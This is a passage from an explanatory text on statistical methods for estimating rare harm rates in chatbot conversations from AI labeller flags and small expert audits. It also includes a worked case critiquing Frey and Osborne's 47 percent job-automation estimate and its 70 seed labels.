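Here V is the variance across conversations, with flags and "harmful" verdicts counted as 1. With 100,000 conversations, the second part is negligible. The first depends on the labeller's mistakes, which are 20 false alarms and 2 misses per 1,000 conversations. V(flag − expert verdict) is therefore 0.0218 − 0.0178² = 0.0215, and the standard error is √(0.0215 / 500 + 0.0000003) = 0.0066, or 0.66 percentage points.

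That is worse than the 0.44 points from using the same 500 expert labels without the labeller. The audit contains about 11 labeller mistakes but only about 5 harmful conversations, so the labeller's average error is harder to estimate precisely than the harm rate. When harm is rare, the plain method beats expert labels alone only if the labeller's mistakes are rarer than harm.

The tuned version, usually called PPI++, fixes this by giving the labeller less weight:

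estimate = share harmful in the audit + λ × (share flagged in the whole pool − share flagged in the audit)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the labeller. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed λ gives an estimate that is right on average, even when the labeller is biased, and that the best λ makes the variance no larger than with expert labels alone. For yes-or-no labels, Chen, Lu and colleagues show that the best λ is almost exactly the share of flagged conversations that are harmful minus the share of unflagged ones that are. In the example, these shares are 28.8 percent and 0.2 percent, so λ is about 0.28.

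The table shows how the methods' estimates change when the audit happens to contain too few or too many false alarms. In each row, the experts find 5 harmful conversations, and the labeller flags 4 of them.

| False alarms in the audit | Rogan-Gladen | Plain method | Tuned method | Experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 15 | −0.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

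False alarms don't affect the experts' own estimate, but an unusual number of harmful conversations in the audit does, and the labeller helps correct for this. If the experts find 8 harmful conversations, their estimate is 1.6 percent. If the labeller flags 7 of those 8 and raises the usual 10 false alarms, it flags 3.4 percent of the audit but only 2.78 percent of the pool. This suggests that the audit has a higher share of harmful conversations than the pool, so the tuned method lowers the estimate to 1.4 percent. Over many audits, the tuned method's standard error is 0.39 percentage points.

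Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the plain method always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the labeller is perfect, and that no method in a broad class has a smaller variance than the tuned one. On their chatbot preference data, with 40 to 50 human labels each time, the average width of the 90 percent intervals was 27 to 30 percentage points for the tuned method, 35 to 44 for the plain method and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. The Rogan-Gladen intervals cover so much of the possible range, 0 to 100 percent, that they give a developer almost no information about the true share.

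### Labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases

The labeller is more useful for choosing which conversations the experts see. A random audit of 500 contains only about 14 flagged conversations, although 80 percent of all the harm is in the flagged group. The experts can instead label 250 random flagged conversations and 250 random unflagged ones. The developer then weights each result by the size of its group:

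estimate = 0.0278 × share harmful among the flagged + 0.9722 × share harmful among the unflagged

With the true shares, this is 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 percent. The variance is

0.0278² × 0.288 × 0.712 / 250 + 0.9722² × 0.00206 × 0.998 / 250 = 0.0000006 + 0.0000078

so the standard error is 0.29 points. To get the same precision from a purely random sample, the experts would have to label about 1,180 conversations.

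| Method | Expert labels | Standard error | Random labels needed for the same precision without a labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 500 random | 0.83 points | 140 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 500 random | 0.66 points | 230 |
| Experts alone | 500 random | 0.44 points | 500 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 500 random | 0.39 points | 640 |
| Weighted groups | 250 flagged, 250 unflagged | 0.29 points | 1,180 |

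More than 90% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged conversations, so an even split isn't quite the best one. Using about 110 flagged and 390 unflagged conversations would lower the standard error to 0.25 points, though a developer would need a rough idea of both shares to know this in advance.

The weighted estimate's standard error can be far too small when the sample of unflagged conversations contains no harmful ones. A sample of 250 contains only half a harmful conversation on average, and about 60 percent of the time it contains none. The estimate is then about 0.8 percent, and the usual formula, filled in with the observed shares, gives a standard error of only 0.08 points because it treats the unflagged group as certainly free of harm. The resulting range, roughly 0.6 to 0.96 percent, excludes the true rate. By the earlier 3/n rule of thumb, up to 1.2 percent of the unflagged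 conversations could be harmful, so the overall harm rate could be almost 2 percent. A developer should report that upper limit instead.

### Why the savings are limited

A labeller that costs almost nothing per case might seem able to replace most of the experts' work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that it often can't. They first show that, with random audit cases and yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method can do better than the tuned one. However many cases the labeller processes, it multiplies the value of each expert label by at most

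1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the labeller's flags and the experts' verdicts. In the example ρ² is 0.22, so the factor is about 1.29, and 500 labels do the work of about 640.

Their main theorem concerns an AI judge that evaluates another model. If the judge agrees with the correct verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² is at most one half. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge saves at most half the expert labels.

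The example meets this condition because 99 percent of the chatbot's conversations are harmless, while the labeller agrees with the experts on 97.8 percent of conversations. The limit is easiest to understand when harm is rare. A labeller that is wrong at least as often as harm occurs could at best catch every harmful conversation and wrongly flag an equal number of harmless ones. Half its flags would then be wrong, and ρ² would be just under one half.

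Dorner and colleagues present this as a problem for judging new models that may be more capable than the judge. When harm is rare, the limit applies more widely, to any judge that disagrees with the experts on more than 1 percent of conversations, however capable it is. A second human expert could also fall under the limit, and in most of the clinician studies described earlier, two experts disagreed far more often than that.

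The paper's experiments used models from 2024 on general-knowledge questions and preferences between answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities helped a little, but the limit still held for judges weaker than the model they evaluated.

There are two practical ways around this limit. One is to use a labeller that makes clearly fewer mistakes than there are harmful cases. If the specificity in the example rose from 0.98 to 0.999, ρ² would be 0.71, and 500 labels would be worth about 1,700. Such accuracy may be realistic when a case is much easier to judge than to handle well, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised labeller. The other is to choose the audit cases non-randomly, since the theorem covers only random samples. The even split between flagged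 and unflagged conversations multiplies the value of each label by 2.4. Dorner and colleagues are less hopeful about grouping cases, but they compared methods that all used the same groups, so their result doesn't include the benefit of the grouping itself.

A developer can use the same quantities to plan an audit. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) works backwards from the variance to the number of labels needed. In the example, a standard error of 0.2 points would require about 2,500 expert labels on randomly chosen cases if experts were used alone, about 1,900 with the tuned method, and about 1,050 with the even split. At a harm rate of 0.15 percent, which OpenAI estimated for signs of suicidal intent, using experts alone would require over 16,000 labels on randomly chosen cases to get a standard error of one-fifth of the rate.

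### Very small audit sets

The promise that the tuned method is never worse than experts alone assumes that the developer knows the best λ. In practice, λ comes from the same audit, and with few labels it can be badly wrong. *No Free Lunch* (2025) works out when the method still helps for data that follow a bell curve. With n expert labels, a version that estimates λ and the harm rate on separate parts of the audit helps only if the correlation exceeds

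1 / √(n/2 − 2)

With 500 labels, that is 0.06, which almost any labeller can meet. With 20 labels, it is 0.35.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses simulations to set stricter rules. The paper's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 human labels, and it pulls λ towards a more stable value when the audit is small. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By that standard the labeller in the example, at 0.22, is barely usable, but Dorner and colleagues' formulas imply that even a weak labeller is worth having if it is free. The two views are compatible if the developer has thousands of expert labels and can estimate λ well. With only a few dozen labels, Arawjo's caution seems right.

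None of these thresholds is reliable when harm is rare. The labeller in the example, with a correlation of 0.47, passes the bell-curve rule with only 13 labels. But at a harm rate of 1 percent, 15 random labels contain no harmful conversation 86 percent of the time. The experts' share and the estimated λ are then both zero, so the tuned method gives a harm rate of zero with a standard error of zero. Even with 100 random labels, this happens more than a third of the time. The number of harmful cases in the audit is therefore a better guide than the number of labels.

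### Reusing an audit when conditions change

All these estimates assume that the audit represents the cases in question. Angelopoulos and colleagues also require that the labeller was not trained on the audit labels. Researchers disagree about what to do when the audit is not representative.

Lee and colleagues defend Rogan-Gladen because it can survive a change in the harm rate. Suppose an audit took place when the harm rate was 1 percent, the rate then fell to 0.15 percent, and the labeller's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The labeller now flags 2.12 percent of conversations. With the old audit, the average results are:

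| Method | Estimated harm rate | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.34% | 0.15% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.81% | 0.15% |

The tuned method does worst because it relies most on the experts' old labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues prefer it because it has the smallest variance. But they assume that the audit and the pool come from the same source, and they leave changes over time to future work. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether that assumption holds for a given developer. But with an audit of only 500 random labels, Rogan-Gladen's standard error here would be about 0.8 points, so being right on average would be of little use.

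Its advantage also disappears if the labeller's error rates change. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) warns against auditing the labeller on one model's answers and reusing those error rates for another model, a shortcut that Lee and colleagues' result makes tempting. Any difference in error rates between the two models' answers is divided by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so a small J makes it much larger.

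Fiedler tested this on biology questions with known correct answers, where one model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. The raw count wrongly put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with a shared audit made the error worse, putting that model 33 points behind (interval 19 to 49). The tuned method, with a separate audit for each model, correctly put it ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. For one of the models, J was only 0.09, meaning the labeller barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

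Fiedler recommends checking whether J is high and similar for both models before sharing an audit. This check is sensible, but it isn't enough when harm is rare. A second chatbot might have the same harm rate of 1 percent but a blunter style that changes the labeller's sensitivity to 0.81 and its specificity to 0.97. J is 0.78 for both chatbots. The labeller flags 3.78 percent of the second chatbot's conversations, and correcting this figure with the first chatbot's audit gives an estimated harm rate of 2.28 percent. A developer would conclude that the second chatbot is more than twice as harmful as the first. Comparing the specificities directly would reveal the problem, if the audit is large enough to measure them.

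### Limits on the labeller's errors

Some of the instability comes from clearly wrong estimates, such as a negative harm rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) rules these out. Its method finds the harm rate, sensitivity and specificity that together best fit the audit and the flags in the pool, while keeping the labeller's sensitivity and specificity within ranges based on the audit. These ranges are narrower when the audit has more labels.

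If the audit in the example finds that the judge flagged 4 of 5 harmful conversations and raised 10 false alarms, sensitivity must be between about 0.52 and 0.89, and specificity between about 0.970 and 0.985. These limits exclude only fairly extreme values, and they improve the estimate only modestly. Shen and colleagues report up to about 9 percent lower mean squared error than other methods that don't divide the cases into groups, or about 5 percent lower typical error. Dividing cases by the judge's confidence reduced mean squared error by up to about 30 percent, or typical error by about 16 percent.

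In return, they accept an estimate that may be wrong on average, which supporters of prediction-powered inference set out to avoid. For a single internal decision, a little bias is probably acceptable if it makes the typical error smaller. It is less acceptable in yearly reports to a regulator, because a bias that always points the same way would not average out over the years.

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the harm rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert that limit into a share of flags. For a limit of 2 percent, the labeller in the example would flag

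0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0356

or 3.56 percent. If the developer knew the error rates exactly, the chatbot would pass with anything below about 3.46 percent, and it would pass easily with 2.78 percent. But with error rates estimated from 500 random labels, the cut-off falls to about 2.4 percent to keep the chance of approving an unsafe chatbot at 5 percent. The chatbot fails, although its true harm rate is half the limit.

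Feng and colleagues call the difference between known and estimated error rates the "Oracle Gap". They admit that their test approves fewer safe models than tests based on prediction-powered inference, but defend it because it shows the developer what kind of mistakes the labeller makes. A developer can get that useful information from the same audit and still use prediction-powered inference, the more powerful method, to decide whether to approve the model.

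### What flags cannot reveal on their own

Without expert labels, the harm rate can't be determined from the AI's flags. A labeller with a specificity of 0.9722 would flag 2.78 percent of conversations even if none were harmful. One with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 0.80 would flag the same share if about 3.5 percent were harmful. Labelling more conversations wouldn't distinguish these two cases, because the expected share of flags is the same in both.

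Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* for judges that compare two answers. Such judges often prefer longer or more elaborate answers, and developers try to estimate this preference from the comparisons and remove it. But if every elaborate answer is a little better and the judge is correspondingly less biased towards elaboration, the predicted verdicts are exactly the same. In 48 sets of comparisons by real judges, the data gave no information about how much of a judge's preference came from quality and how much from bias, and 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

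A "debiased" score therefore depends on an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the correction helped when quality and elaboration were weakly correlated, but did harm when the correlation exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across set-ups. They offer two remedies. A developer can show the judge short and elaborate versions of the same content to separate the effect of elaboration from that of quality, or obtain trusted labels for a few answers and apply the correction only if it brings the judge closer to those labels. With at least 10 trusted labels, this check never led to a harmful correction in 6,000 simulated decisions.

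This conflicts with Shen and colleagues less than it may seem to, because they take their ranges for the labeller's errors from expert labels rather than trying to identify bias from the judge's verdicts alone. If a developer takes the ranges from somewhere else, such as an older model's audit, the result is only as reliable as the assumption that those ranges apply.

### Errors in the experts' own labels

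Every correction in this section treats the expert labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and also assume that the experts either never disagree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Suppose 1 percent of conversations are harmful, but all the experts overlook the same 30 percent of them, perhaps because they don't know a new slang term for suicide. Every method that works correctly will then estimate 0.7 percent, and a larger audit will only narrow the range around that wrong estimate. No formula can detect this error, because the labeller's errors can be measured only against the expert labels, and the data contain nothing to check those labels against.

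Rarity magnifies the experts' false alarms as much as the labeller's. If they consistently mistake 0.5 percent of harmless conversations for harmful ones, the estimate rises from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. Even random slips do damage. An expert who picks the wrong label on 1 percent of cases, in either direction, will report

0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198

which is almost twice the true rate. Labelling more conversations doesn't help with this, but labelling each one more than once does. If three experts slip independently and the majority decides, the figure falls to 1.03 percent.

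## Worked case: 47 percent of jobs from 70 labelled occupations

The 47 percent estimate comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). The study is about jobs rather than safety, but it is useful here because its seed labels, its method and several later checks are all public, which is rare for safety labels. By August 2019 it had more than 4,100 citations, according to Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019), and other researchers had applied its scores to countries from Finland to South Africa.

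### From 70 labels to 702 scores

The procedure had five steps:

1. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford University. They read each occupation's description and task list in O*NET, a US government database, and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the tasks if the relevant big data were available. An occupation got a 1 only if they considered all its tasks automatable, and otherwise a 0.
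2. They labelled only the occupations they were most confident about. This gave 70 seeds, 37 labelled automatable and 33 not.
3. They described every occupation by nine O*NET features, chosen to represent three obstacles to automation. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces stand for perception and manipulation. Originality and fine arts stand for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stand for social intelligence.
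4. They trained a classifier on the seeds and used it to give all 702 occupations in their data, including the seeds, a score between 0 and 1.
5. They called occupations that scored 0.7 or more "high risk" and added up the people working in them, which gave 47 percent of employment. Another 19 percent worked in medium-risk occupations, with scores from 0.3 to 0.7, and 33 percent in low-risk ones.

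The classifier is a *Gaussian process*. It treats each occupation as a point in a space with nine dimensions, one for each feature, and assumes that occupations close together are about equally automatable. It measures closeness by

similarity = e^(−distance² / 2ℓ²)

where the software chooses the length ℓ to suit the data. Two occupations at a distance of ℓ have a similarity of 0.61, and at three times that distance it is only 0.01. Each automatable seed therefore pulls up the scores of the occupations around it, each non-automatable seed pulls them down, and distant seeds hardly matter. The combined pull is a number f, which the model converts into a probability:

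probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and an f of 0 gives 0.5. Because f returns to 0 far from every seed, an occupation unlike any of them scores about 0.5.

A middling score can therefore mean that the nearby seeds have mixed labels, or that there are no nearby seeds. Frey and Osborne didn't separate the two. They suggested reading the scores as a rough timeline, with a first wave of automation, a "technological plateau" for the medium-risk group, and a second wave once engineers had solved the problems of creativity and social intelligence. But an occupation that resembles none of the seeds would get a medium score whether it was easy or impossible to automate. Coelli and Borland think the clustering of scores near 0 and 1 probably results from the type of model and the nearly even split of labels among the seeds, and isn't evidence of waves.

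### What the AUC of 0.894 measures

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 labelled occupations and had it score the other 35. They did this for 100 different random splits and measured the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen automatable occupation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-automatable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier averaged 0.894, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, a simpler method.

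That is a good result, and it shows that the labels follow a pattern in the nine features. But the experts had felt confident about every occupation in the test, so the result doesn't cover the unclear ones among the 632 occupations they didn't label. Frey and Osborne took the 100 splits as evidence that slightly different seeds would have led to much the same results. The splits support this only if the replacement occupations are also clear cases.

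The AUC also doesn't test whether the scores are at the right level, which the 47 percent figure depends on. Halving every score would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the highest score would fall from 0.99 to about 0.5. No occupation would reach 0.7, so the share of jobs at high risk would drop from 47 percent to zero.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reports that the classifier had a sensitivity of 81 percent and a specificity of 94 percent on the seeds. The published scores give the same figures at the 0.7 cut-off, where 30 of the 37 automatable seeds count as high risk and 31 of the 33 others don't. Cohen's kappa is 0.74. These figures overstate the classifier's accuracy on new occupations because it was trained on the same 70 labels.

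The classifier was no more confident about these seeds than about the other occupations. It gave medium scores to 14 of the 70 seeds (20 percent) and to 131 of the 632 other occupations (21 percent). The other occupations may have been no harder, but more likely the classifier's confidence has little to do with what experts find difficult, as Kordi and colleagues found when they compared human and model difficulty on benchmark questions.

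### Whether other experts would have chosen the same labels

In early 2017, Walsh asked 200 authors from leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts which of the 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. He also asked readers of the news site The Conversation, most of whom were presumably not experts.

| Who labelled the 70 occupations | Called automatable or at risk, on average |
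|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's group | 37 |
| AI experts | 31.1 |
| Robotics experts | 29.0 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 36.5 |

The original total of occupations labelled automatable was closest to the non-experts' total. If high-risk employment fell in proportion to this total, the 47 percent would become about 40 percent with the AI experts' average and 37 percent with the robotics experts' average. These are rough estimates, since the real change would depend on which occupations changed labels and how many people they employ.

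The differences between individual experts were larger. The AI experts' totals had a standard deviation of 10.8, so an expert who called 21 occupations at risk and one who called 41 would both be fairly typical. That is a wide range for occupations that Frey and Osborne had chosen because their labels seemed clear.

Walsh's survey has limits too. It asked about risk over two decades, which is not quite the same as asking about state-of-the-art equipment. He published totals but not results for each occupation, so people with the same total may have chosen different jobs. Each page mixed five occupations the classifier had ranked high with five it had ranked low, which may have encouraged people to call about half of them at risk.

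Coelli and Borland were surprised that accountants and auditors were labelled automatable. A label of 1 was supposed to mean that a machine could do all of an occupation's tasks, but according to O*NET, accountants and auditors interview workers, advise managers and design accounting systems. Coelli and Borland also object to telling experts to assume that big data is available, because collecting information is part of many jobs. Of 13 non-routine office and professional occupations that the experts labelled automatable, 12 had average or above-average ratings for getting information.

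They suspect that technology experts tend to overestimate technology. Walsh's results are evidence against this as a general rule, because his AI and robotics experts were more cautious than the public. It could still be true of the small group that labelled the 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne didn't publish each member's labels or explain how they combined them, so outsiders can't calculate how much the members agreed.

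The 70 seeds also include no computer occupations, no protective services such as policing, and no jobs in installation, maintenance or repair. About 50 of the 702 occupations are in that last group, and their scores run from 0.003 for supervisors of mechanics to 0.99 for watch repairers. All of these scores come from seeds in other lines of work, and the test on held-out seeds couldn't show whether they were accurate.

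### The dexterity puzzle

Frey and Osborne argued that robots struggle with irregular objects and cluttered spaces, so work that needs skilled hands should be harder to automate. Coelli and Borland found the opposite pattern in the automatability scores. Occupations that scored near 1 needed on average about 1.07 points more manual dexterity than those that scored near 0, on a scale where the 70 hand-labelled occupations averaged 1.8. Finger dexterity and cramped spaces also went with higher scores. In the hand-labelled occupations, none of these three features was clearly related to automatability.

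This is partly because the features overlap. Managers, teachers and therapists use their hands little but need originality or social skill, which lower their scores, so comparing dexterity alone with the scores mixes these effects. When Coelli and Borland put all nine features into one logistic regression on the seeds, manual dexterity and cramped spaces made an automatable label less likely, as the theory predicts. But finger dexterity and negotiation made it more likely, which makes little sense. With 70 seeds and nine overlapping features, none of these estimates is very firm.

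Coelli and Borland mostly blame the hand labels. They class 11 of the 70 labelled occupations as routine manual work, including sewing machine operators, bus drivers and sheet metal workers. Frey and Osborne's group labelled all of these automatable except plumbers. A classifier trained on these labels therefore has few examples of manual skill making a job hard to automate.

The features may also be a source of error. O*NET's example of a medium level of manual dexterity is packing oranges into crates as quickly as possible. This fast, repetitive task is much more like factory work than like finding a leak under an unfamiliar sink. Frey and Osborne had irregular objects and surroundings in mind, and a feature that measures hand speed captures these poorly.

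### How the cut-off changes the total

Frey and Osborne gave no particular reason for setting the threshold for high risk at a 0.7 probability of automation. Coelli and Borland tried other thresholds and two other models trained on the same 70 labelled occupations. The figures are shares of US employees in 2010.

| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's scores | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with curves and interactions |
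|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 58% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 56% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 43% | 49% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 38% | 51% |

With the original scores, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the total from 64 to 31 percent. Changing the classifier at a fixed cut-off of 0.7 shifts the total by only about 7 points. The cut-off therefore mattered more than the classifier. Frey and Osborne tested the classifier carefully but chose the cut-off without using data.

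If the scores were accurate probabilities, the expected share of automatable jobs would be the average score weighted by employment, and no cut-off would be necessary. The table and the original shares of low-, medium- and high-risk jobs put this average between 53 and 67 percent, so the 0.7 cut-off didn't inflate the total.

But the scores can only be probabilities that Frey and Osborne's group would have labelled an occupation automatable. The paper treats this label as a noisy measurement of whether the occupation is truly automatable, though it has no data on the truth. If the group was too optimistic about machines in general, the scores are therefore too high in general.

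### How the same seeds led to 9 and 14 percent

Two studies reached much lower totals without collecting new expert labels. In one of them, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) estimated that 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk. They argue that machines replace tasks, not whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks.

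Arntz and colleagues matched Frey and Osborne's scores to US workers in PIAAC, an international survey in which people report what they do at work. The survey had only broad occupation codes, so each worker matched several detailed occupations with different scores. They estimated how the scores related to workers' tasks and other characteristics, used the result to decide which score suited each worker best, and repeated the process. They then applied the resulting formula, which predicts a worker's score from the survey answers, in 21 countries.

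They argue that the total is lower because even people in high-risk occupations do some work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face. Coelli and Borland doubt that this explains most of the gap. They point out that the data had only 39 broad occupation groups and a limited list of tasks, so the formula couldn't distinguish well between occupations within a group.

Weak information can lower the total even if every job stays the same. Suppose half of all workers have a true score of 0.95 and the other half 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.7, half of them are at high risk. Now suppose the survey answers can only sort workers into two equally large groups, with 65 percent high scorers in group A and 35 percent in group B. The best prediction for everyone in group A is

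0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.635

and for everyone in group B it is 0.365. The average is still 0.5, but nobody is above 0.7, so the share at high risk has fallen from 50 percent to zero. Less informative features pull predictions towards the middle, and a high cut-off turns this into a smaller total.

*Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018) also started from the 2013 expert assessment and used PIAAC, but with more detailed occupation codes and features closer to Frey and Osborne's three obstacles. The Canadian part of the survey made the finer codes possible (Quintini, 2019, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*). In the study, 14 percent of jobs scored above 0.7, or over 66 million across the 32 countries in the survey (IZA World of Labor, 2018, *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported*).

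Another 32 percent of jobs in that study scored between 0.5 and 0.7, so lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would raise the total from 14 to 46 percent. Much of the apparent conflict between 14 and 47 percent comes from how many scores lie just below 0.7. But the study doesn't necessarily agree with Frey and Osborne, whose total at 0.5 was 64 percent and covered only the US.

The estimates of 9, 14 and 47 percent also share a weakness, because all three are based on the same 70 labels. If the label for accountants is wrong, the error can affect all three estimates, so agreement between the studies would not have been evidence that the labels were right.

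### Frey and Osborne's reply

In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) defended their estimate against both studies. They insisted that it measured how many existing jobs machines could do "from a technological capabilities point of view" and was never a prediction of how many would disappear or when. They added that such a figure isn't extraordinary by historical standards, since over 40 percent of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent are now.

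The 2013 paper supports them on the main point. It explicitly does not try to estimate how many jobs will be automated, and it lists wages, regulation and public resistance among the factors it leaves out. But it says the high-risk jobs could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", which readers could easily take for a forecast. An opinion piece in IndustryWeek later summarised the study as estimating that technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of US jobs within 20 years. The example of agriculture shows that a large shift is possible, but it would fit an estimate of 30 or 60 percent just as well.

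They also objected to the 9 percent study's use of features such as workers' sex, age, education and income. With these, a female taxi driver with a PhD appears safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. Osborne and Frey had found that people in automatable jobs tend to earn less and have less education, and they complained that the study had turned these outcomes into inputs. They acknowledged that the 14 percent study had avoided this mistake. The objection is strong because a pay rise doesn't make a job harder to automate. Income may help predict the scores, but it is a shortcut, like image size in MSSBench.

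Osborne and Frey accepted that their method ignores differences between people in the same occupation. They doubted that these differences could explain the gap between 14 and 47 percent, because most truck drivers do much the same work, and they asked for the distribution of scores within each occupation. They also expected firms to simplify work to suit new machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but in rich countries nearly all of them ended up with tractors. Osborne and Frey also warned that broad occupation groups lose information, so two or three occupations might account for the whole 14 percent.

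Frey and Osborne argued that the dispute should be settled by hiding some of the 70 labels and seeing which model predicted them better. They considered this the only reasonable test because both models got all their information about automatability from those labels. Their classifier had a higher AUC than the linear model in the 14 percent study. They also took this as support for the classifier's many scores near 0 and 1, which they attributed to its confidence.

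This is a fair way to compare two methods of extending the same labels. It can't show whether the labels are right, how well either model does on unclear occupations, or whether the scores are too high or too low. A year earlier, Walsh had collected labels for the same 70 occupations from 301 experts. Comparing both models with those labels would have been a better test, although it would still have covered only 70 occupations.

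### Waiters and the restaurant without them

Osborne and Frey gave one example of their classifier improving on the experts. The experts had labelled waiters non-automatable, but the classifier gave them a score of 0.94 because the job's features resembled those of occupations labelled automatable. Osborne and Frey considered this "proven right" by Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters that they said had opened in 2016.

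Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019 and turned to selling software to other restaurants. Neither its opening nor its closure shows whether the experts or the classifier labelled waiters correctly. A restaurant can fail for many reasons, and a chain with no waiters shows only that some customers will collect their own food, as they had long done in cafeterias. It doesn't show that a machine can do everything waiters do in an ordinary restaurant, which is what a label of 1 was supposed to mean.

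Waiters are also only one of six seeds for which the score and the label fall on opposite sides of 0.5.

| Occupation | Experts' label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Waiters and waitresses | Not automatable | 0.94 |
| Hunters and trappers | Not automatable | 0.77 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | Not automatable | 0.69 |
| Transportation, storage and distribution managers | Not automatable | 0.59 |
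| Judicial law clerks | Automatable | 0.41 |
| Surveyors | Automatable | 0.38 |

The classifier disagrees with the experts about hunters and trappers, rating them as probably automatable. It seems much more likely that the nine features miss what makes hunting difficult, such as finding an animal that is hiding, than that the experts were wrong. The features may also miss something about waiters, so disagreement with the experts doesn't by itself show that the classifier has found their mistakes.

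This kind of smoothing can correct a careless label if the occupations around it are alike, but it can also erase a correct label on an unusual occupation. The score looks the same either way, so someone has to examine the occupation again. For waiters, this could have meant asking the experts which tasks they thought a machine couldn't do, then checking whether any of the nine features measured those tasks. When a classifier's output conflicts with an expert's safety label, the developer should likewise go back to the experts before replacing the label.

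### Employment from 2013 to 2018

Coelli and Borland also tested whether US employment grew more slowly over the next five years in occupations with higher scores than in others. They didn't expect the high-risk occupations to vanish, because Frey and Osborne had made no such forecast.

Employment grew slightly more slowly in high-risk occupations than in the rest, by about 7.4 percent compared with 10.9 percent, but the difference could be due to chance. The relation was clearer when the exact risk scores were used instead of the two categories. Employment in an occupation with a score of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a score of 0.

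Most of this relation disappeared when Coelli and Borland controlled for a much simpler classification of jobs as routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive. The gap in growth between scores of 0 and 1 shrank to 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.85. The four categories alone explained 8.2 percent of the variation in growth, and adding the scores raised this only to 8.4 percent. Routine cognitive jobs, such as filing and data entry, grew by about 1 percent, while each of the other three categories grew by 11 or 12 percent.

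The classifier seems to have largely reproduced the older categories of routine and non-routine work, putting 81 percent of routine cognitive employment at high risk, compared with 12 percent of non-routine cognitive employment. This is some evidence that the scores contain sensible information, but it also means that 702 separate scores look more precise than they are. Some individual scores predicted badly. Personal care aides, for example, scored 0.74, but their number rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

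The comparison is a weak test of whether jobs can be automated. A machine may be able to do a job long before it is cheap enough to use, and an ageing population can create work for care aides whatever robots can do. Five years is also short for an estimate about the next decade or two, and 2018 was before language models came into wide use. The results show that the scores added little to employment forecasts for those years, but they don't show that the scores were wrong about what machines can do.

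### A second survey with 156 experts

Osborne later helped run a study that fixed several of these problems. For *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (Duckworth, Graham and Osborne, 2019), 156 experts in AI and robotics supplied 4,599 labels for individual tasks. The tasks again came from 70 occupations, but the researchers chose occupations to represent the whole range of features rather than only clear cases, with some preference for large and familiar ones.

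Experts also answered a simpler question. They rated how fully existing technology could automate a task, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely), or said they were unsure. On average, they rated their confidence in their answers at 68 out of 100. Duckworth and colleagues combined the labels with a Bayesian method similar to Dawid and Skene's, averaged the results for similar tasks, and trained a Gaussian process to score 2,067 work activities.

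They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within half a point of the experts' combined label.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 64.5% |
| Neural network | 60.4% |
| Giving every activity the average score | 57.5% |
| Random forest | 51.7% |
| Ordinal regression | 45.1% |

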